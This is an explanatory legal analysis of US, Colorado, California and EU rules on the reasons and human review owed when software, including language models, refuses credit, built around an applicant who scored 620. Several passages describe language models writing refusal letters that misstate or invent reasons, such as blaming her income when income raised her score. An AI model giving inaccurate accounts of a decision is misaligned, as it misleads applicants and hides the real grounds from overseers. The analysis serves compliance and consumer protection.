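The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices. Form C-1 lists 23 reasons, from "Bankruptcy" to "Length of employment", each with a checkbox, and has a line for any other reason. A lender that properly uses the form satisfies the duty to give specific reasons.

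The CFPB designed the form's list around common factors. If the list lacks the real reason, a lender may not tick the "closest identifiable factor", but it can add its own reasons to the form or fill in the line marked "other". For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Form C-1 has no box for high utilisation, which was the largest deduction for the applicant with 620 points. The closest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but utilisation compares debt with the credit limit, not with income. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit has 90% utilisation, although $900 is a small debt for most people with a job. The form also has a box for "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the false but plausible reason in the earlier example.

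### Do the CFPB's circulars on AI still apply?

The CFPB issued two circulars about complex credit models in 2022 and 2023, but neither is in effect as of December 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025 and shows no later reinstatement.

Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the same duty to lenders that use the sample forms. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender treated profession as a sign of future earnings. (Another sample form, C-3, includes "Type of occupation".) A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to disclose more than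 "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

The CFPB withdrew the circulars along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, points out that the agency objected to issuing guidance in general and did not criticise the content of individual documents. It therefore advises consumers' lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning in court.

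That advice is sound for most of what the circulars contained, because they were never binding on lenders and mainly restated rules that were.

| Point | Withdrawn guidance | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A complex model is no excuse for missing reasons | Circular 2022-03 | Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models |
| The closest box on a form is not enough | Circular 2023-03 | The official commentary on the sample forms |
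| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Circular 2023-03 | Only the general duty to be specific |
| Existing customers get notices too | An advisory opinion from 2022 | Regulation B's 30-day deadline for existing accounts |

Losing the circular's examples matters most for decisions based on unusual data, because the regulation has no equivalent examples. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a court would have to decide without current CFPB guidance. The official commentary is more secure than the circulars were, because the CFPB adopted it after public comment and can't withdraw it as easily.

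Enforcement may have changed more than the law. NCLC reports that the CFPB is reducing its own enforcement and leaving most of it to others. State attorneys general and banking regulators can still act. Applicants can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they first need some sign that the reasons were false.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the notice rules. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also removes liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group without intent to discriminate.

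None of these amendments changes § 1002.9 or the sample forms. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The new rule also confirms that a lender must send the usual notice when it rejects someone who does not qualify for one of the special programmes.

The change may still make accurate reasons more important. An applicant who suspects discrimination can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge a neutral practice for its effects alone. She may have to show that the lender intended to treat her differently, and she could use a stated reason that conflicts with the lender's records as evidence.

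The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court on 29 October over the three protections that the new rule narrowed (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if they win, the rules on reasons will stay as they are.

### Which letters to the 620-point applicant comply?

The accuracy rule applies to the text that the applicant receives, however the lender produced it. The table applies this rule to the original scorecard, in which utilisation lowered her score by 35 points, the missed payment by 20 and the short history by 10, while her income raised it by 5.

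| How the lender produced the reasons | What the letter states | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Template filled from reason codes | "Proportion of available credit in use; recent missed payment; length of account history" | Yes |
| Sample form with the closest boxes ticked | "Excessive obligations in relation to income; delinquent credit obligations; limited credit experience" | No, because the lender did not score her debts against her income |
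| Language model that rewords all three codes | "You were using most of your available credit, had recently missed a payment and had a short account history." | Yes |
| The same model with an added explanation | The same sentence, then "This suggests that your income can't support another loan." | No, because her income raised her score |
| Language model that receives only the top code | "You were using most of your available credit." | No, because the missed payment was also a principal reason |
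| Language model that guesses from her file | "Your income is insufficient for this loan." | No, for the same reason as the added explanation |

The letter must list the missed payment, because without that deduction she would have scored 640 and received the loan. It is less clear whether the letter must list her short history, because without that deduction she would have scored only 630, and a lender might argue that it was not a principal reason. Listing it is safer and gives her more information.

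A letter written by a language model with no access to the scorecard could comply if the model happened to name the right three factors. But the lender would not know which of its letters were right, and the experiments described earlier suggest that few would be.

The rule is hardest to apply when a language model replaces the scorecard and makes the decision itself. Under the commentary, a credit system that doesn't meet certain statistical standards is "judgmental", and its reasons must relate to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but here no person makes it. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, so a lender can't cite just any unfavourable fact in the prompt on the grounds that the model reviewed all of it. A model's own account of its principal reasons is unreliable. To test a reason such as a missed payment, the lender could remove it from the file, run the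 decision again and see whether the outcome changes.

Some errors would be easy to prove even then. In the mortgage experiment described earlier, small models often cited credit history although the prompt contained none. A lender that gave that reason in a notice would be citing a factor the model could not have used.

The added sentence about income in the table shows the risk of fluent text. "Length of account history" means only that this factor was a main reason for the refusal. Suppose a language model instead writes, "Your accounts are only eight months old, which shows limited experience with debt, and you are likely to qualify once they reach two years." This adds an exact age, an interpretation and a prediction. The age may be in the prompt, but the lender's scorecard supports neither the interpretation nor the prediction. The law requires none of the three, so the lender takes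 on extra risk unnecessarily. The weaker language models also often got the direction of an effect wrong when rewording correct factors, which can't happen with a bare factor name.

### Standard forms or specific text?

The main advantage of standard forms for lenders is certainty, because proper use of a sample form satisfies the regulation and compliance staff can approve every sentence before any customer sees it. Individually written letters cost more to check, and one badly worded sentence can violate the regulation.

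Lenders also object to regulators changing the requirements through guidance. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, generally prefers formal rules because rulemaking gives the industry a chance to comment. But its *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more* acknowledges that some of the withdrawn documents had given credit unions clarity and flexibility. The objection has little force against the ban on ticking the closest box, which was already in the official commentary. It is stronger against the circular's examples about shopping data, which went further than the commentary.

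Consumer advocates want to preserve the reasoning in those examples because a general label may give an applicant nothing to act on. The 2023 circular cites a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of reducing credit limits partly because customers had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who read only "purchasing history" could not tell which purchases had counted against her, or notice if the lender had confused her with somebody else. Specific reasons can also expose discrimination that a broad category hides.

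The consumer advocates have the better argument about content, but that doesn't mean a language model should write each letter. "Purchases at pawn shops" is specific and could still be a fixed entry on a lender's list. A scorecard with 40 factors needs about 40 such entries, which a lender can write and check once. This is harder for models with thousands of inputs, where a template with blanks for details such as the type of shop may work better. Either way, the lender keeps most of the certainty of a standard form, and the applicant learns what counted against her.

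### Does anyone have to check?

Neither Regulation B nor the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a person to approve the reasons before the lender sends them, so a lender can let software score an application, select the reasons and send the notice without any employee seeing it. If the notice offers reasons only on request, it must name a person or office that will provide them, but that contact does not have to reconsider the refusal.

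The law gives lenders some incentive to check their reasons. Under a provision reproduced by OMB.report, a mistake in a notice is not a violation if it results from an "inadvertent error", and the lender must correct it as soon as possible after discovering it. Regulation B limits this defence to mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happen despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly protects businesses that can prove they maintained reasonable procedures.

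A lender that gives its language model the right reason codes and regularly compares a sample of letters with the decision records could probably use the inadvertent-error defence for an occasional wrong word. The defence would probably not cover a lender that has a model guess the reasons from applicants' files, because that design predictably produces false reasons. The comparison may not need a person, since a program that matches every letter against its reason codes might also count as a reasonable procedure.

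The closest thing to a review on request is the right to dispute a credit report. Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. The applicant could dispute it with the bureau, have it removed and apply again with a score of 640 points. But the bureau would have checked only its own data, not the lender's decision. She would also have little reason to look for the error if the lender's letter mentioned only her income.

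A refused applicant who wants a person to reconsider the decision itself must therefore rely on the lender's own policy or on state law, such as Colorado's rules on automated decisions. Those rules also address lenders that already send federal notices.

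## When do US state laws on automated decisions require human review?

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado can ask a company to have a person reconsider a loan refusal that software helped to produce. Federal credit law gives them no such right. The Colorado right applies only to certain kinds of decisions, not including refunds, and only when the review is "commercially reasonable". California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day but exempt most of the data that lenders use. Neither state requires a person to check an AI-generated explanation before the consumer receives it.

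### Which decisions does Colorado's act cover?

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which sets narrower rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The governor signed the bill two weeks after it was introduced. According to the legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate approved the final text 34 to 1, and the House had passed it 57 to 6.

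The act defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and produces output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A score counts as output, so the definition covers a lender's ordinary scorecard as well as a language model. The table shows how the act's main terms apply to the applicant who scored 620 when she needed 640, and to the customer who wanted to return her headphones.

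| Term | Meaning in the act | Loan refused at 620 points | Refund refused for headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential decision | A decision about access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or about terms that could in effect deny access | Yes | No, because retail sales are not on the list |
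| Materially influence | The output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects its outcome, for example by scoring or ranking | Yes, because the score decided the case | No, because there is no consequential decision to influence |
| Adverse outcome | A decision that denies, ends or materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or sets terms so much worse that they have a similar effect | Yes | The refusal hurts her, but the act gives her no rights |

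In Colorado, the headphones customer would have to rely on general consumer law and the shop's own terms, even though software alone refused her refund and a language model misstated the reason.

The act does cover some decisions in a shop. If the customer had asked to pay for the headphones in instalments and software had turned her down, that would be a decision about a financial service. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the Attorney General's draft of August 2026, lists instalment plans. It also lists "transmitting or exchanging funds", which is best read as covering services such as money transfers, not a shop's refusal to send a customer a refund.

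The act's list includes insurance claims decisions, but insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data. A customer whose insurer declines a claim for broken headphones may therefore have no right to a review under this act.

The act also excludes fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks. A lender that refuses someone because a fraud model flagged her could argue that she can't ask for a review, even if the model matched her to the wrong person.

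### What does a meaningful review require?

After an adverse outcome, the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and "the principal factors used to generate the output".

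Under the Colorado act, someone with access to the principal factors who reviewed the loan refused at 620 points would see that the applicant's income had raised her score. But the reviewer's task is to reconsider the decision, and the act doesn't mention the refusal letter. The reviewer could therefore correctly confirm the refusal without learning that the letter gave "insufficient income" as the reason. California's AB 1609 doesn't require a customer service agent to have any information about the factors or how they affected the score.

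A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. Under the August draft, the company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review is unreasonable. The factors include the harm to the consumer, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review, the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, and gives the example of a landlord refusing to renew a lease. A refused personal loan would seldom be that serious.

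Even without the presumption, most lenders would struggle to show that reviews cost too much, because only people who ask receive one. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. The reviews would take 150 hours a year and cost $6,000 at $40 an hour. A very small lender with no trained reviewer has a better argument, and so does a company whose system is so complex that checking one decision takes days.

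### Does the act cover a model that only writes the refusal?

Two exclusions in the act seem to cover a language model that writes refusal letters. The definition of ADMT leaves out a tool that an individual uses only for tasks such as drafting, routing or summarising information for "human review of administrative processing". The definition of a consequential decision leaves out "low-stakes or routine" processes, such as "administrative routing", "customer service triage" and "communication of decisions". Both exclusions had the same wording in the bill that the Colorado General Assembly received on 1 May.

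A lender has a good argument that its letter-writing model falls outside the act. The lender has already used its scorecard to refuse the applicant before the model writes the letter, so the letter can't change the outcome. Sending a refusal is also a clear case of "communication of decisions". If this argument is right, the lender doesn't have to name the language model or its developer when the applicant asks which technology influenced her refusal.

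The exclusion for drafting tools requires an individual to use the tool and mentions human review, so it fits an underwriter who asks a model for a draft and then reads it better than it fits letters sent automatically. However, the odd phrase "human review of administrative processing" may be a slip for "human review or administrative processing", which would extend the exclusion to drafts that nobody reviews. The lender probably doesn't need this exclusion, since it can rely on "communication of decisions" instead.

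Even if the letter-writing model is excluded, the loan decision is still covered because the scorecard influenced it. The lender therefore owes the applicant a written disclosure and an opportunity for review. If the language model writes that disclosure, the lender is responsible for what it states. The exclusion for routine processes applies only to those that do not materially influence access to a covered service. For example, a lender could not claim this exclusion by calling its software "customer service triage" if the software sent weaker applicants to a queue that nobody opened.

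Whether the applicant has any rights under the act therefore depends on how the lender made the underlying decision. Suppose an underwriter reads an application without using a score, refuses it and asks a language model to write the letter. The model could misstate the underwriter's reasons as badly as it could misstate the reasons for a scorecard-based refusal. Yet the applicant could not demand a review under Colorado's act, because no ADMT influenced the refusal. Federal law would still require accurate reasons. If a single language model both refuses the loan and explains the refusal, the applicant can ask for a review, even if the lender calls the explanation mere communication.

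A refusal letter may also influence a later decision. If the applicant complains and the lender's staff rely on the letter when deciding whether to reopen her case, the false reason becomes part of the basis for that decision. The lender would then find it harder to argue that the letter-writing model had no influence on any decision.

### What would the written disclosure have to contain?

Under SB 26-189, a company must describe an adverse decision and the role ADMT played in it, in plain language, within 30 days of the decision. It must also explain the consumer's rights and how to find out more, including which data the system used and where it came from. The law does not itself require companies to give reasons, so a lender could arguably describe the role in one sentence: "An automated system scored your application."

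The act leaves the details to the Attorney General, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed its first draft on 11 August and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. An interim draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) responded to it for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Attorney General appears not to have published final rules by early December, so the provisions below may still change.

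The August draft would require more than a description of the system's role. A company would have to state the principal reasons for the adverse outcome specifically and accurately. If a reason rested on a score, the company would have to give the consumer that score and identify the data behind it. If a reason rested on an inference, such as a guess about her income from her address, the company would have to disclose the inference. It would also have to tell her if a single fact led to automatic refusal, or if the system lacked information it needed.

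Under another provision of the draft, a company breaks the rules if it "is not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" for the system's influence on the outcome. A lender that asks a language model to guess the reasons from an applicant's file, without the decision record, would fail this test even if the guess were right, because the lender itself would not know the reasons. The draft doesn't require a person to check the explanation, so a lender could comply by generating its letters from its reason codes.

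The draft rules would have a limited effect on ordinary loans because they defer to the federal adverse action notice. A lender that has to send that notice would comply by adding instructions for getting more information about the ADMT and an explanation of the applicant's rights, then sending the combined notice within 30 days of the decision. The duty to give the 620-point applicant accurate reasons would therefore still come mainly from federal law, while Colorado would add the opportunity for human review.

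The act's own wording is stricter for lenders. A federal notice is enough only if it "also satisfies" the state requirements, which include describing the role of the ADMT. A cautious lender would add a sentence about its scoring system to the federal notice, whatever the final rules provide.

Colorado's rules on reasons would apply in full to financial decisions that don't trigger a federal notice. The August draft gives the example of a bank whose software sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections because it infers from her location, credit score and payment history that she is unlikely to pay. The bank would have to disclose that inference and the data behind it. If a language model wrote a letter saying instead that she had ignored three reminders, which the bank's software had never considered, the letter would violate the proposed rules.

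### How would a review work?

If a Colorado lender refuses the 620-point applicant on 1 February 2027, it must send her the disclosure by 3 March. If she asks on 10 March for a review, then under the August draft the lender must acknowledge her request by 20 March and finish the review and answer her by 24 April.

The reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who made it. Managers must not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The independence rule is easy to satisfy when a scorecard made the decision, because no employee made it. Protection from managers may matter more, because a reviewer who keeps overturning refusals costs the lender money or exposes a fault in its system.

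In its answer, the lender must state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what kind of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why he reached that result. The reasons must be specific to the evidence and "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". The lender must also keep a record of the evidence available to the reviewer and of his written justification. The applicant would receive a second set of reasons, from someone with access to the principal factors, and might learn on 24 April that her income was not the problem.

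However, a false reason in the first letter could lead the reviewer to check the wrong thing. Under the draft, the reviewer is to choose the type of review according to the consumer's request and circumstances. An applicant who believes she was refused because of low income will probably send payslips. The reviewer may check them, find that the lender had the right income and confirm the refusal. Nobody would have checked whether the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. The applicant can avoid this by first asking for the personal data used in the decision, which under the draft includes her score and every input about her. But she then has to compare the data with the letter herself.

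In one example in the August draft, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card at the checkout, and she asks for a person to review the refusal. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Such a limited review is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires reviewers to consider relevant primary evidence and not to default to the output. For the loan at 620 points, a reviewer who followed the example would only add up the points again and confirm the total.

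The draft also provides that "ADMT may not assist" in the review, which would prevent a lender from using a second model to check the first. The ban may not cover every AI tool, because the act's definition of ADMT excludes some tools that only summarise information for human review. A reviewer could perhaps still rely on an AI-written summary of the file, including any mistakes in it. A language model could probably also write the answer to the applicant after the reviewer had decided, since that is again communication of a decision. That answer might then misstate the reviewer's true reasons, just as it might misstate the scorecard's.

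### What if a person agrees with the software?

Many lenders use a score as only one part of a decision. The act applies if the score "materially influences" the result, which is difficult to prove when a person made the final choice. The August draft offered two standards. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), under either one an output is presumed to materially influence the decision if, for example, it limits the available options or sets a threshold. The standards differ in how easily a company can rebut that presumption, and the second is easier for companies, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026).

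The October draft adopted the second standard, according to Crenshaw. It presumes that the output influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". A company can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

The Chamber wants to delete the part about consistency with the outcome. It argues that the rule confuses correlation with causation, since a careful underwriter may reach the same conclusion as the software from everything else in a file. It also fears that companies will have less reason to have people review outputs if the act covers the decision anyway.

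The first argument is logically correct, but a presumption exists because influence is hard to observe. The lender knows what its underwriter read and how long she spent on it, but the applicant doesn't. The second argument omits the rebuttal, which benefits a company that does a genuine independent review. The rule could still burden a lender whose underwriters work carefully but write little down.

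The Chamber also wants the Attorney General to confirm that tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, are not covered at all. The October draft already lets companies cite consistently applied cut-offs to rebut the presumption. A full exemption is reasonable for a simple rule, such as a maximum income for a grant, because a person set the limit and the software only compares two numbers. But when a lender with a pass mark of 640 refuses an applicant who scored 620, the lender chose only the pass mark, and the score came from a system that weighed the applicant's data. If a fixed pass mark were enough to avoid the act, a lender that refused people automatically could avoid human review, while a lender that sent them to an underwriter might have to offer it.

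### What else do businesses and consumer groups want?

The Chamber's most practical objection is that the Attorney General may publish final rules only days before they take effect. It wants companies to have at least 12 months from publication to comply. It also complains that the office has not published a cost estimate. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also raised the short deadline on 26 October, along with possible conflicts with existing laws. The objection to the deadline is fair, because a lender can rewrite a notice in a few weeks but needs longer to recruit and train reviewers.

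The October draft would also require a company to tell consumers each source of their personal data, including data brokers, and to give them the final score or ranking on request. The Chamber would prefer that companies disclose only categories of sources and of underlying data. It warns that people could use scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates.

That risk is real for fraud models, which criminals can probe with repeated applications. The concern is weaker for credit, where federal law already makes lenders disclose a credit bureau's score if they used it in a refusal. An applicant given only a category such as "credit history" would also lose the easiest way to check the letter, because she would not see that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment.

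The Chamber argues that, for human review, the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the October draft is still more prescriptive than that. This summary leaves out half of the act's definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, have access to the principal factors and not default to the output. The Chamber's objection is stronger against the parts that the Attorney General added in August, such as the rules on steering by managers and on detailed records.

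Consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific request in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposing reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered. Thornhill argues that people need to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it. The applicant who sends in payslips after a false letter about her income illustrates the problem.

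### Will Colorado enforce the act from January?

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's original AI law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that law on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler instead says the Attorney General gave an assurance that he would not enforce it over the summer. On 8 October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended.

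None of this necessarily delays the new act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that SB 26-189 would take effect on 1 January unless xAI's pending challenge delayed it. xAI would probably need different arguments against the new act, because it mainly requires notices and gives consumers rights, while the original law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination.

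Enforcement is likely to start slowly. The Attorney General has told companies he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt, according to Crenshaw. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he considers correction possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A lender could correct a false letter by sending a true one, but that would not help an applicant who had already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

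Consumers can't sue under the act, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional full-time employee. With so few resources, the department will depend heavily on complaints, and consumers rarely complain about reasons that are false but plausible.

### California exempts decisions with enough human involvement

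California's regulations on automated decision-making technology fall under the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that meet that law's thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

State laws differ on human review mainly in how they define the technology. California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

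Suppose a lender sends borderline cases to an underwriter, who studies the score and file of the applicant with 620 points and refuses her. If the underwriter meets California's three conditions, the scorecard isn't ADMT and the applicant has no rights under the regulations. Colorado's October draft would presume that the score influenced the refusal, because the underwriter reviewed it and reached the same result. The applicant could ask for a second person to review the case unless the lender rebutted that presumption.

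When California's rules apply to a financial decision, a business must normally let consumers opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but it can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Refused consumers therefore can't demand an appeal if the business offers the opt-out. The business must then make the decision another way for consumers who opt out, but it doesn't have to reconsider decisions ADMT has already made about consumers who didn't.

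Consumers can also ask a business to explain how it used the ADMT. The explanation must cover the system's logic, the outcome for that consumer and how the business used the output to reach it. It must describe the logic well enough for the consumer to understand how the system processed their data, although the business can withhold trade secrets. The explanation could reveal that the decision letter gave the wrong reason. But the regulations don't require a person to write or check the explanation, so the model that wrote the letter might write the explanation too.

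A model that only writes refusal letters is even more clearly outside California's definition than Colorado's, because it doesn't replace anyone's decision-making. In both states, the decision behind the letter determines the consumer's rights.

California's ADMT rules do little for most borrowers, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That act protects people who apply for personal credit, even if the lender refuses them, so the exemption covers most data in an ordinary loan application. Colorado's act has no equivalent exemption, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that it covers data sets that California leaves out. A self-employed Californian who borrows for her business has a better chance of using the state's rules, because the federal act covers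 only credit for personal, family or household purposes.

The next table shows the likely result when software alone makes the decision and the company is large enough for both laws.

| Decision | Human review in Colorado | Human appeal or opt-out in California |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for headphones refused | No | No |
| Instalment plan for headphones refused | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Usually not, because of the financial-data exemption |
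| Personal loan refused at 620 points | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Insurance claim for broken headphones declined | Usually not, because of the special rule for insurers | No, because insurance is not on California's list |

### Minnesota and Connecticut give a right to the reason

Under Minnesota's privacy law, if a company uses profiling (the automated evaluation of personal data) to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the consumer can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision and what she could do to get one in future. If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. But the law doesn't require a person to carry out the re-evaluation, so the company can run the corrected data through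 the same software.

Connecticut introduced a similar right to the reason in July 2026, but it grants re-evaluation after a correction only for housing decisions. A refused refund for headphones is not significant enough to be covered by either law. Both states also exempt data covered by the federal financial privacy act, so the applicant who scored 620 usually couldn't use these rights to learn that paying down her credit cards would have raised her score to 655.

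## What do EU and UK laws on automated decisions require?

EU law requires the explanation of an automated decision to describe what the software really did, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025. Since 20 November 2026, EU law has also entitled people to a human review if a lender used software in refusing them a consumer loan, although several member states were late in passing the necessary laws. The UK has weaker versions of these protections. All of these rights depend on how the company reached its decision, so if software had no part in a refusal, a language model can write the letter without triggering any of them.

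### When does the GDPR apply to a refusal?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

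A company may still leave such a decision to software if it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

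The GDPR doesn't define human intervention. Under non-binding guidelines that European privacy regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data. Colorado's definition of a meaningful review is similar.

Under Article 15, she can also ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its consequences for her. The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

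A refused applicant might therefore receive a refusal letter, an answer to her request for information and a reply after the human intervention. A language model could write all three. The GDPR does not require the refusal letter to give reasons, and it does not require a person to check any of them before the company sends them.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. At present, a consumer refused a loan by software can argue that automation wasn't necessary because the bank used to have loan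 officers decide. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

Governments seem to have been unconvinced at first by the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, revised the Commission's proposal. The draft appeared to drop those changes, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

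EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy part of the package, and the campaign group noyb analysed these amendments in its *Ranking* (2026). The Council and Parliament have yet to agree on a final text, so the original Article 22 still applies as of December 2026.

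### SCHUFA: when is a score already a decision?

Many banks buy a score from a credit bureau instead of calculating their own, which makes it unclear who made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a score in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau.

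She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA produced automatically. The score significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low.

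Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have owed applicants an explanation, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The bank generally could not have given them one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the court's reading, SCHUFA's scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The prohibition applies even if the person being scored does not object.

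The court did not say what percentage of a lender's decisions must follow a score for the lender to be drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its pass mark probably meets the test. A bank whose underwriters read the files and approve 30 of those 100 has a better argument that the score did not determine the outcome.

The missing information is the main difficulty for a model that writes the refusal letter. Suppose the 620 points came from a bureau and the bank received only the total. The bank's language model can truthfully write that the score was below 640, but it would be guessing if it cited high utilisation, a missed payment or insufficient income. A faithful letter would give the score and name the bureau. The bureau would then owe the applicant an explanation if the bank draws strongly on its scores.

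Under the ruling, it also matters whether the model writes its text before or after the decision to refuse a loan. If an underwriter refuses the loan first and a model then writes the letter, the text doesn't affect the outcome and is not a decision. But if a model reads the file and drafts a reasoned refusal, and the underwriter approves nearly every such draft, the draft largely determines the outcome. By the court's reasoning, the model has then probably made the decision, even if the letter has the same wording as one written afterwards.

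### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what must an explanation convey?

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had carried out an automated credit assessment and found that she could not afford it.

The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost. It had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The company provided nothing further after the judgment, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment because it considered that explanation sufficient.

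CK went back to court, and the Vienna court found clear signs that the information was false. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score indicating very good credit, but the assessment used by the phone company had classed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who recommended that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers.

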